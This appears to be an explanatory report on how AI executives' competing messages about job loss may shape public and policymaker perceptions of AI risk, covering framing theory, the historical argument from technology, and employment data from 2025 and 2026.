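# How corporate narratives about AI and jobs shape public and policymaker views of AI risk

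## What a corporate narrative is and how it could change views of risk

Leaders of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) forecast its effects on work in speeches and essays, which journalists and governments draw on. Some predict that AI will eliminate a great many jobs, others that its effect on employment will be mild or even good. Researchers in communication and political science have long studied how such messages change public opinion. A further question is whether messages about AI and jobs also change how people see dangers that have little to do with employment, such as cyberattacks or AI systems that escape human control.

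On 25 May 2026, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke in Vatican City at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. He saw "a real possibility" that AI will displace human labour on a very large scale, and called support for the people affected a moral imperative (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). The next day Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney by video that he expected no global collapse of employment. He said he was "delighted to be wrong" and that AI had eliminated fewer white-collar jobs than he had feared (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'*).

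Someone who hears only Olah may start to worry about her own job (egotropic concern) or about everyone else's (sociotropic concern). She may also worry that a system able to do most people's work could do other kinds of damage. Or she may focus so much on jobs that she pays little attention to other risks from AI. Someone who hears only Altman may worry less about jobs and then about AI in general. He may equally start to think about mass unemployment because Altman brought it up, or take Altman's admission that OpenAI's executives had been "pretty wrong" about social and economic effects as a reason to doubt their next forecast. Reading the two speeches more closely will not show which of these reactions occur.

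### Narratives, frames and risk perception

A corporate narrative is an account of AI's effects that a company, its leaders or groups it funds repeat to the public or to governments. Repetition distinguishes it from a stray remark. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) noted that Olah was restating a position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* described Altman's appearance as one step in a wider softening of tone among AI executives. A message that AI will remove many jobs is a warning, and one that its effect on jobs will be mild, temporary or positive is a reassurance. A common reassurance is the argument from history, that AI will create new jobs because earlier technologies did.

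A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its aspects prominent and so suggests a judgement. This definition goes back to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which gives frames four functions: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Olah's remarks do all four, though unevenly. He defines the problem as displaced labour and gains that never reach the poor, attributes it to a few wealthy countries doing most of the development, and judges that the world owes help. He acknowledges that no mechanism for sharing the gains exists, and asks outsiders to keep up the pressure. Altman's message has much less in it, because if no apocalypse is coming, there is no problem to define and listeners have little reason to ask for a remedy.

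Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind when people think or decide. Writers can raise it through placement, repetition or a familiar symbol, but Entman stressed that it also depends on the reader. Someone who already fears for her job may remember one line from the bottom of a page even if her neighbour forgets the headline. So finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone.

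Risk perception covers how likely and how bad people judge a harm to be, and how much they worry about it. People can think a harm is likely without worrying about it. A plumber, for example, may be almost certain that AI will replace translators but not be worried by it. Worry also doesn't always lead to policy demand, the wish for government to act, because a worried person may distrust the government more than she distrusts AI. And many people who want a law never write to a representative or change their vote. A survey that measures worry therefore doesn't measure demand for regulation or what people do. Policy demand also differs by risk, and a voter could easily support a response to one risk but not another. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes wage insurance and tax incentives against layoffs to address job loss, and mandatory outside testing of powerful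 models to address other dangers.

### Framing, agenda-setting, persuasion and information

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) distinguish two types of frame, and Graves-Sandriman (2026) adopts their distinction in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*. Equivalence frames present the same facts in different words. The classic example, which Entman retells, is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Offered a programme that would save 200 people for certain or one with a one-third chance of saving everybody, 72 percent of subjects chose the certain option. When the experimenters described that option as 400 deaths, 22 percent chose it. Emphasis frames stress different sides of an issue, and the facts need not match. Olah and Altman differ in emphasis but also in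 what they predict, which makes the effect of their words harder to label.

Agenda-setting concerns which issues get attention. In the founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, before the 1968 presidential election. They asked each voter to name the main issues regardless of what politicians were saying, and sorted the political news those voters received into 15 categories. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in prominent news items and the voters' own emphasis was .967, where 1 would be a perfect match; for minor items it was .979. McCombs and Shaw added that correlations do not prove that the media set the agenda. They quoted Bernard Cohen's earlier verdict that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what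 to think about".

Reuters and The Next Web each put "jobs apocalypse" in the headline of a story about why Altman thought it unlikely. So did Gadget Review, in *Sam Altman Walks Back AI Jobs Apocalypse Warning Ahead of IPO Season*. A reader who skims these headlines may be reassured that a jobs apocalypse is less likely but also think about it more often.

Persuasion changes what people believe. Chong and Druckman's way of writing an attitude shows how this differs from framing:

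attitude = *v*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂ + *v*₃*w*₃ + …

Each *v* is how good or bad a person thinks the thing is in one respect, and each *w* is how much that respect matters to her. The weights add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener rates AI +6 for medicine, −8 for jobs and −9 for cyberattacks, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Her overall attitude is −2.6. A reassurance that persuades her changes the rating for jobs, say to −2, which raises the total to −0.2. A frame instead changes the weights. If, with her original ratings, the weight on jobs falls to 0.2 and the difference goes to medicine, the total is +0.2. If the difference goes to cyberattacks, the total is −2.8, so she likes AI slightly less than before even though she gives jobs less weight. The formula cannot predict where the weight will go, so researchers have to measure it.

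Plain information would be a fact new to the listener, given without emphasis on any side of it. Few statements qualify, since choosing one fact means leaving out others, and Entman held that frames work as much by what they omit as by what they include. Scholars disagree about how broadly to define framing. De Vreese and Lecheler accept in *Framing Theory* that no single definition is generally agreed on, and Graves-Sandriman cites critics who find definitions based on salience too loose to be useful. According to Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, agenda-setting research has moved towards framing because it now covers which attributes of an issue get attention as well as which issues do. If one group in an experiment reads Olah's speech and another reads Altman's, the facts, the emphasis and the speaker all differ, so any of them could explain a difference in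 the groups' answers.

### A reassurance that is true and also pays

Altman's remark is a hard case for these distinctions because much of it was right on the evidence available at the time. Gadget Review cites Yale Budget Lab research through March 2026 that found no meaningful change in unemployment among workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. Axios reported that the rise in US unemployment since 2023 had come mostly in the least exposed sectors, and that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed had grown by more than 18 percent in a year while openings overall fell. Two months later, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact on the US labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts that finding with Amodei's warnings.

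The remark also suited OpenAI. Gadget Review points out that it came as the company prepared to sell shares to the public and aimed for $280 billion in revenue by 2030.

The two facts are compatible, and together they draw attention to the scope of Altman's claims. The figures support his claim that AI had not yet eliminated many jobs, but they give much weaker support to his forecast that it will not, and his reassurance moves from one to the other without marking the change. National averages can also hide losses in particular occupations, though The Next Web reports that Altman conceded customer support work will largely disappear. His remark therefore contains both information (there were fewer losses than he feared) and an attempt at persuasion (there will be no collapse), and it emphasizes total job losses over how they are distributed.

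Warnings can also serve commercial interests. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that fear of mass unemployment, when people treat AI as a force of nature, mainly benefits companies that sell AI and employers who gain from low wages. Some critics call Amodei's predictions "doom marketing", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026). In the same article, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, calls the idea that AI will wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous". Amodei says he warns people so that policymakers and companies have time to adapt. Olah told the Vatican audience that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. Since everyone in this argument sells something, their motives are a poor guide to whether their claims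 are true. Motives also don't show how a claim will affect people, because a reassurance may calm them or fail to, whether or not it is true.

### Four links, and the evidence each one needs

For a speech in Sydney to change what a voter elsewhere thinks about AI and cyberattacks, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Companies speak about AI and jobs.
2. News and social media carry the message.
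3. The public and policymakers change their views of job risk.
4. Their views of other AI risks change.

The easiest point to document is that companies promote a narrative. This requires enough dated, first-hand texts to show repetition and, when the speaker is a research group or a campaign, a record of who funded it.

The usual method for studying the media is content analysis, in which researchers collect a defined set of texts, sort what is in them by written rules, and count. Graves-Sandriman searched a newspaper database for British articles with "generative AI" or a similar term in the headline or opening, and had 240 left after removing duplicates. She read 20 closely to find recurring themes, listed words for each theme, and had software count those words across all 240. She then checked each hit by eye, because a word can mean something else in context. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli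 Fricker (2025) also found limits to automated coding when they compared it with hand coding of AI news from four countries in *Voices and Media Frames in the Public Debate on Artificial Intelligence*. The software found topics fairly reliably but was poor at picking up individual positions, and it overestimated the role of politicians, because a person named in an article is not necessarily speaking in it. A program that measured the success of Altman's message by counting his name would include attacks on him in the total. Entman similarly criticized coders who simply add up positive and negative statements, since three critical sentences near the end do not offset a headline. Even careful content analysis covers only what outlets published, so learning what readers took from it requires other evidence.

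Observing readers is not enough to establish the third link, because people's views can also shape what companies say. AAP's *Aussie bank quietly testing customer AI companion* reports that the Commonwealth Bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, had noticed more uncertainty and anxiety among his staff. Executives may well offer reassurance because people are already anxious, in which case worry and reassurance would rise together even if every reassurance worked.

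A survey experiment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and prior opinion, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the texts. Some studies, including *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), ask the questions both before and after reading. In that study, a text warning of AI's dangers had a substantial effect on participants' perceptions of AI.

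The control group reads nothing, or reads something unrelated. If 46 percent of people who read a warning call themselves very worried about jobs, against 34 percent of people who read a reassurance, the warning may have raised worry, the reassurance may have lowered it, or both. If the control group stands at 40 percent, each text moved opinion by six percentage points. A fall from 40 to 34 percent is six percentage points but 15 percent, and news reports often confuse the two. The six-point fall is also a net change, since ten in every hundred readers may have stopped being very worried while four became very worried. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that six-point effect is about four points either way. With 250, it is about eight, and the researchers could not tell the effect from zero.

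Researchers commonly take these measurements minutes after people finish reading. By the following week, readers may have forgotten the text or heard the opposite from a rival company. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, use the term "framing contests" for such rivalry, in which groups push competing ways of seeing AI. Early measurements can therefore overstate the lasting effect, and only a second survey of the same people, days or weeks later, shows how much of it remains. Experiments can also understate the effect, because people usually read an experimental text once but encounter a corporate narrative many times. Researchers can seldom assign policymakers to groups at random, so evidence about them has to come largely from testimony, documents and votes.

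The other risks in the fourth link are misuse, misinformation, loss of control and concentration of power. Misuse means that people use AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks, fraud or biological weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. Concentration of power means that a government, a company or a small group uses AI to escape democratic checks. Amodei's essay covers most of these alongside job loss. The companies that talk about jobs also bear much of the responsibility for these other risks. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, experts assign specialised AI developers primary responsibility for false information and for weapons and cyberattacks.

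To test this link, an experiment has to vary only the message about jobs and then ask the same people about the other risks, ideally with the questions in random order, because a question about jobs can itself bring jobs to mind. Such an experiment could test Amodei's view that public hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, people who read a convincing reassurance about jobs should object less to a data centre near their town, even if the text never mentions one.

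## The argument that AI will create jobs because earlier technologies did

The figures behind Altman's reassurance in Sydney described the labour market up to the spring of 2026. To get from there to a forecast, people who expect AI to do little harm to employment usually rely on the argument from history. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Earlier technologies took over tasks that people had done for pay.
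2. Growing demand and new kinds of task replaced the jobs that went.
3. AI is like those technologies in the respects that matter.
4. So AI will also replace the jobs it removes.

Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who now leads a $500 million effort to prepare American workers for AI, told the news site Semafor that every general-purpose technology has raised productivity, employment and wages, and that she knew of no reason AI would be different. She also admitted that she could not say what new jobs AI would create or when, and that she worried about the people who would lose out in the meantime.

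She was right to add that, because the conclusion covers only the number of jobs, not how long the replacement takes, whether the new work pays as well or whether the same people get it.

### What happened after earlier technologies

In a co-written post on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Karafiol (2025) argues that people have feared machines since at least Aristotle's time, yet the unemployment rate has shown no long-run rise through the arrival of locomotives, cars and computers. When Ford's assembly line cut the price of a Model T from $850 to $260, more people bought cars, and dealerships, garages and service stations hired staff. A flat unemployment rate is good evidence against permanent mass unemployment, but weaker evidence that displaced workers did well, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and doesn't account for pay.

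English textile workers went through two rounds of mechanisation with opposite results, though the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century, are the stock example of people who were wrong to fear technology. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers* recounts both rounds, drawing on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The spinning machines of the 1770s displaced people who spun yarn at home, but yarn became so cheap and plentiful that many of them found work weaving it. The power loom arrived about a generation later. One loom produced more than 10 to 20 handweavers could, and the factories needed few people to tend it. Handloom weavers in the English cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806, twice a factory worker's wage, but 99 pence in 1820, while factory pay stayed at around 120 pence.

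David Ricardo, the most prominent economist of his day, told his fellow members of the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* accepting that machinery could enrich the country and at the same time "render the population redundant".

Wages stagnated outside weaving too. Economic historians call the years from roughly 1790 to 1840 the Engels pause, because British output grew fast while working-class wages did not. IWB Blog, a blog about technology and work, repeats a defence of the machines from *The Economist*, which says historians now blame much of the hardship on high food prices caused by wars and trade policy. That is a fair point about real wages, meaning what pay can buy, but it does not explain why handloom weavers' pay fell in pence. Whatever the cause of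 the pause, even factory workers saw little real wage growth between 1806 and 1835, by which time a weaver who had been 20 in 1806 was 49. Even if better jobs came eventually, they may have come only in time for the weavers' grandchildren.

Bank tellers are the favourite modern example. Banks kept employing them for a while after cash machines took over handing out notes. The usual explanation is that branches became cheaper to run because they needed fewer tellers, so banks opened more branches. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, notes that teller employment fell sharply over two decades as activity in branches shifted. The example can therefore be used to reassure or to warn, depending on which years it covers.

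These arguments usually mention electrification only in a list of examples. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, listed it with agriculture and the internet, and acknowledged that a town that loses its factory may not be better off. The effects of electrification took a long time to appear. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most American manufacturers reorganised production around them only in the 1920s.

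David Autor, an economist at MIT, and his colleagues found that roughly 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in occupations that had appeared since 1940, according to IWB Blog's summary of their work. This is the best single figure for the premise about new tasks, though it does not show which technologies created the new work. Until 1980, much of that work was mid-skill work in factories and offices. After that, new occupations appeared mainly at the top, in professional and technical jobs, and at the bottom, in services such as care and catering. Knowable Magazine adds that the pay of Americans in the middle stagnated or fell in real terms from the 1980s.

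### How demand decides the number of jobs

When workers become more productive, employment can rise or fall, depending largely on how much more customers buy when the price drops. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If a 1 percent cut in price raises the quantity sold by 1.5 percent, *e* is 1.5.

Suppose a technology makes workers *A* times as productive, so that each unit of output needs 1/*A* of the labour it used to. Suppose also that the price follows the cost down, to 1/*A* of its old level. With a constant elasticity, customers then buy *A*ᵉ times as much as before. Employment is output multiplied by labour per unit, so:

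new employment ÷ old employment = *A*ᵉ × 1/*A* = *A*ᵉ⁻¹

If productivity doubles and the elasticity *e* is 1.5, output rises to 2.83 times its old level and employment to 1.41 times. If *e* is 0.5, output rises to only 1.41 times its old level and employment falls to 0.71 times. The elasticity has a larger effect on employment when the gain in productivity is larger.

| Elasticity | Employment if productivity doubles | Employment if productivity rises tenfold |
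|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 of old level | 0.32 of old level |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times old level | 3.16 times old level |

The bottom row is the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it because demand grows faster than efficiency. The British economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines improved. Applied to labour, the paradox requires *e* to be above 1. Lichtenberg gives the example of a lawyer whom AI makes ten times as productive. Legal advice gets cheaper, more people buy it, and the profession grows if the lower price brings in more than ten times the work.

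There are examples on both sides. Karafiol cites a study of Japanese nursing homes, which are short of staff and serve a growing elderly population. The study found that homes that adopted robots also had more caregivers and nurses. In agriculture, better machinery greatly reduced the number of workers because people eat only a little more when food gets cheaper. The new jobs Dimon had in mind when he mentioned agriculture had to come from other industries.

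In May 2026 Amodei applied this reasoning to AI. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. The tenfold figure follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly, productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p* is 0.9. But employment then stays the same only if customers want ten times the output. If they want three times as much, seven in ten workers are no longer needed.

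The result also depends heavily on *p*. If checking the AI's work takes up another tenth of the old hours, people still do 20 percent of the job and productivity rises fivefold. If AI does 99 percent, productivity rises a hundredfold, and demand would have to grow a hundredfold to keep total hours of human work the same. When *p* reaches 1, making the product takes no human labour, however much demand grows.

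The assumption that price follows cost is also generous, because wages are only part of what most things cost. If wages are half the cost, doubling labour productivity cuts the total cost by a quarter, and at an elasticity of 1.5 sales rise by about 54 percent. Since each unit needs half the labour, employment falls to 0.77 of its old level, compared with a rise to 1.41 under the simple formula. Keeping everyone in work would require an elasticity of about 2.4.

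Firms may also keep the savings instead of lowering prices. Genre and Parpais report that the Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed some 7,000 firms about AI in early 2026. The firms expected no significant fall in their selling prices, and they expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Owners and staff would spend some of the extra profits and wages in other industries, which could create jobs there. The formula describes a single market, so it can't settle what happens to total employment. Economists rightly reject the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out (the "lump of labour" fallacy), but that doesn't establish how fast the amount of work will grow, or for whom.

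### Whether AI resembles earlier technologies

At the same event, Amodei himself raised the most common objection to the premise that AI is like earlier technologies. He said that AI is moving faster than they did, and that straining an economy more than usual could cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg interprets this to mean that the Jevons paradox needs time, because customers have to find new uses for a cheaper product, workers have to retrain and employers have to expand. Spinners and weavers had about a generation between one machine and the next, but the weavers were still ruined.

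The standard reply is that firms take up new machines slowly. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Is This Time Different*, which is mainly about robots, estimates that full adoption takes decades and infers that many of today's jobs are unlikely to vanish suddenly. In the French survey, two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) by the start of 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. But they used it mainly in support functions and reported limited gains in productivity. Firms have so far been slower to reorganise their business around AI than to start using it, and the reorganisation matters more for workers, unless employers stop hiring in anticipation of gains they have not yet made.

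AI can also do a wider range of work than earlier machines could. Displaced spinners could turn to weaving because the spinning machine did not weave. Economists at the International Monetary Fund have estimated that AI may affect as many as 40 percent of all jobs, according to Knowable Magazine. A translator who loses her work to AI may find that publishers, law firms and marketing departments are all hiring fewer people for the same reason. Manual work may not be safe either. Senator Bernie Sanders told Semafor that the billions going into factory automation threaten manufacturing and warehouse jobs.

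Autor replies, however, that affecting a job need not eliminate it, because automating some of a worker's tasks often makes the remaining ones more valuable. He hopes that AI could rebuild the middle of the labour market by letting people with less training do more skilled work. He cites a study in which health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound obtained high-quality scans with the help of an AI tool. Heating and air-conditioning technicians can use similar tools to diagnose faults for which they once had to phone an expert. These examples show that such jobs are possible, but not yet that employers will create them in large numbers. The same tools could also let a firm manage with fewer experts and no extra technicians.

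Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, raises a more fundamental objection than speed or breadth. He argues that people could always do some things better than past machines, so the new tasks went to people. Artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level cognitive abilities) could perform any cognitive task, including the new ones. Total demand could then grow enormously without creating much work for humans, and Korinek expects wages would also fall unless governments intervened.

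Defenders of the argument reply that AI's abilities are uneven, so people still have to supervise it and catch mistakes that a competent person would not make. That is true of current systems to some degree, but the reply gets weaker with each generation of models. Scores on tests of software engineering rose from 4.4 percent to 71.7 percent between 2023 and 2024. A stronger reply is that customers want a person to do some kinds of work. Korinek's examples include psychotherapists, childcare providers and religious counsellors, although he offers them as a short-term refuge. Better models would not necessarily take over such jobs, but the number of people they can employ again depends on demand, and there is a limit to how much counselling anyone wants.

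If AI differs from earlier technologies only in speed and breadth, the transition could be longer and harsher than Raimondo hopes, perhaps as bad as the weavers', but new jobs could still eventually replace the lost ones. General substitution is a different kind of change because it removes the mechanism by which the jobs came back. The argument from history is therefore a reasonable guide to AI that does parts of jobs, and a very poor one to AI that can do all of them. AI companies say that they are trying to build both, and people who hear that technology has always created jobs seldom learn which one the speaker has in mind.

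### Employment data from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed US evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a paper by three Stanford economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August 2026. They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. The economists found no sign of widespread job loss from AI.

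Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. This is the study's best-known figure. Part of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 percent of the exposed jobs have gone. A graduate who takes a less exposed job because nobody would hire her as a programmer also widens the gap twice, since she is missing from one group and added to the other. Across all occupations, employment at this age fell by about 2 percent.

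The gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025 and has since widened. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it appears in employment but hardly at all in base pay. Employment has fallen mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues took that distinction from Anthropic's published data on what people ask its model Claude to do, so even this independent research depends partly on an AI company's measurements.

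Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, which leaves open whether AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms, and it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the popular explanation that high rates caused it. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do. The sample also includes only firms that existed throughout the period, which tilts it towards successful ones.

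*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in French hiring across more than 1,500 occupations. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, such as translation and journalism, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks with workers' age.

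Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at around 75,000 permanent hires a year. Young people's permanent contracts also ended 23 percent less often in the exposed occupations, compared with 6 percent less often in the least exposed. People were staying in their jobs, which left fewer vacancies for newcomers, so the shortfall does not equal 75,000 lost jobs. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

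Canadian evidence suggests AI has played a smaller part. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported in November on a Statistics Canada study that found young people were having more trouble getting work, but not necessarily because of AI. Two of the agency's economists, Mehdi and Frenette, had reached a similar view in January in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*. They found that employment had generally grown up to December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI, and they could not separate any effect of AI from the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. Bank of Canada economists did find a higher risk of unemployment in exposed occupations, again because unemployed people had more difficulty finding work there, not because more people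 were losing their jobs. They date the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

The Irish government has also found that AI affects employment mainly through hiring and entry into jobs, Gizmodo reports. People seeking a first job in an occupation exposed to AI therefore appear to be struggling in several countries, though AI's role in this is uncertain. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

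Some firm-level figures are much more encouraging. Semafor cites a study by Ramp, a financial software company, in which firms that adopted AI increased their workforce by 10.2 percent over the next two years. In a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) analysed in May, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. But growing firms may be more likely to buy new tools. Even if AI did cause the growth, demand for one firm's product is far more elastic than demand for the whole industry's, because a firm that cuts its prices can win customers from its rivals. Firms that adopt AI can therefore hire while employment in their industry falls.

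On this evidence, the reassurance that AI has not caused a general loss of jobs was accurate as of mid-2026. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work within years and, according to IWB Blog, that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. Nothing close to that has happened, though the five-year period runs to about 2030. But the figures have since worsened for entry-level white-collar workers, the group he warned about, and reassurances based on national totals leave this out.

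The forecast that new jobs will replace old ones is still almost untested. If AI has so far raised productivity in an occupation by 5 percent, the formula puts employment at 0.98 of its old level with an elasticity of 0.5, and at 1.02 with an elasticity of 1.5. Ordinary variation in hiring would hide a difference that small. French firms' reports of limited gains suggest that many occupations are in roughly this position. Stable employment could mean that demand is growing fast enough to keep people in work, or that AI has not yet changed much. In the second case, today's figures can't show what happens when productivity doubles.

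## What AI company leaders have said about jobs since 2025

What AI executives said about jobs changed quickly in 2025 and 2026, while employment figures moved slowly. In May 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In June 2026, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, forecast a shortage of workers.

### Four kinds of message

Most of these executives' statements about jobs are warnings, reassurances based on history, descriptions of AI as an aid to workers, or appeals to the race with China. Reassurances based on history are surprisingly rare. Jamie Dimon made the full historical argument, but he runs a bank, not a technology company. Heads of technology companies more often predict that work will remain plentiful without making that argument. In Paris, for example, Bezos predicted almost endless demand for builders and entrepreneurs, according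 to The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job*.

Executives who describe AI as an aid say it will take over parts of people's work and make them more productive at the rest. Higher productivity preserves jobs only if customers buy enough of the extra output, so this is a weaker assurance about employment than it sounds.

When AI company leaders invoke the race with China, they are answering people who accept the warning about jobs and conclude that AI companies should slow down. The leaders argue that China would then take the lead, which is not a forecast about jobs.

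One speaker can use several of these messages in a single conversation. In an interview published in Chinese in June 2026, Amodei said that AI might replace large numbers of entry-level white-collar workers within one to five years. He also urged companies to do more with the same resources instead of cutting staff, and wanted the United States to keep its technological lead over China. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), he put the chance that AI causes civilisation to collapse at 10 to 25 percent. A journalist could accurately report that interview under either an optimistic or an alarming headline.

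### Amodei's warnings and his turn to the Jevons paradox

Amodei gave his best-known warning to the news site Axios on 28 May 2025, saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) lists technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields he meant, and quotes his demand that companies and governments stop "sugar-coating" what is coming. US unemployment was 4.2 percent a year later, so even the bottom of his range would more than double it. The Decoder quotes him imagining a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and a fifth of people are out of work. His warning is also a very large claim about what his company's product will be able to do.

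Amodei defended the forecast at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He complained that some critics had missed the time range and thought he was describing the present, though he agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. He then explained why he did not expect a repeat of what happened in farming. Machines at first made farmers more productive at the tasks that remained, even when those were only 10 percent of the job. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, and by then people could find similar work in factories. He acknowledged that AI might follow the same course but said he would "bet pretty strongly against it".

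Besides speed and breadth, he gave two less familiar reasons. The first was that AI seems to climb from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top, as in programming, where it went from mediocre to very strong. If so, it will displace people by general ability more than by occupation, and retraining won't help them much. He feared that they could become an "underclass" without work or on very low wages. The second was that developers look for the gaps in each model and train the next one to fill them. For example, image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many people took for a permanent weakness. This second reason is the more serious problem for the Jevons paradox, which depends on the human share of the job staying roughly the same. Developers can probably close gaps like that one faster than gaps that exist because a client wants a person to be accountable.

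Some economists reply with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, tiny transaction costs could make it pointless to trade with them, and that wages could be very low even where trade continued.

On 5 May 2026, at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services in New York, Amodei sat next to Dimon and invoked the Jevons paradox. Lichtenberg treated this as a change of narrative. The emphasis did change, but the figures of 90 percent and tenfold were already in the January essay. That essay described the 90 percent stage as a step on the way to full automation, whereas in New York Amodei presented it as what happens to a job, then added the caveat about speed. He also said that companies can choose between layoffs and doing more with the same resources.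 He had made that point in January too, when he wrote that the market would eventually produce both and that any competitive AI company would have to serve some of each.

Five weeks later, in his June essay, Amodei again emphasised job loss. He saw a decent possibility of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and thought it might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He warned in a footnote that the pace of AI could overwhelm the Jevons paradox. If demand for labour fell permanently, he expected governments to need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. But in the same paragraph where he raised enduring job loss, he also described Anthropic helping customers find new sources of revenue so that they could do more with the staff they had.

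Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, describes this sequence as a warning, a moderation and a re-escalation. A simpler reading is that Amodei's forecast hardly changed and he stressed different parts of it to different audiences, which in Chong and Druckman's formula means changing the weights but not the ratings.

Amodei talked more about safety in the autumn. In September he told CBS News that the exponential growth of AI was a "warning sign" and a reason to slow down, but the article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, is about safeguards, not jobs. On 25 November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported his warning that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level white-collar workers. This is weak evidence that he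 had said anything new, because news sites often recycle old remarks.

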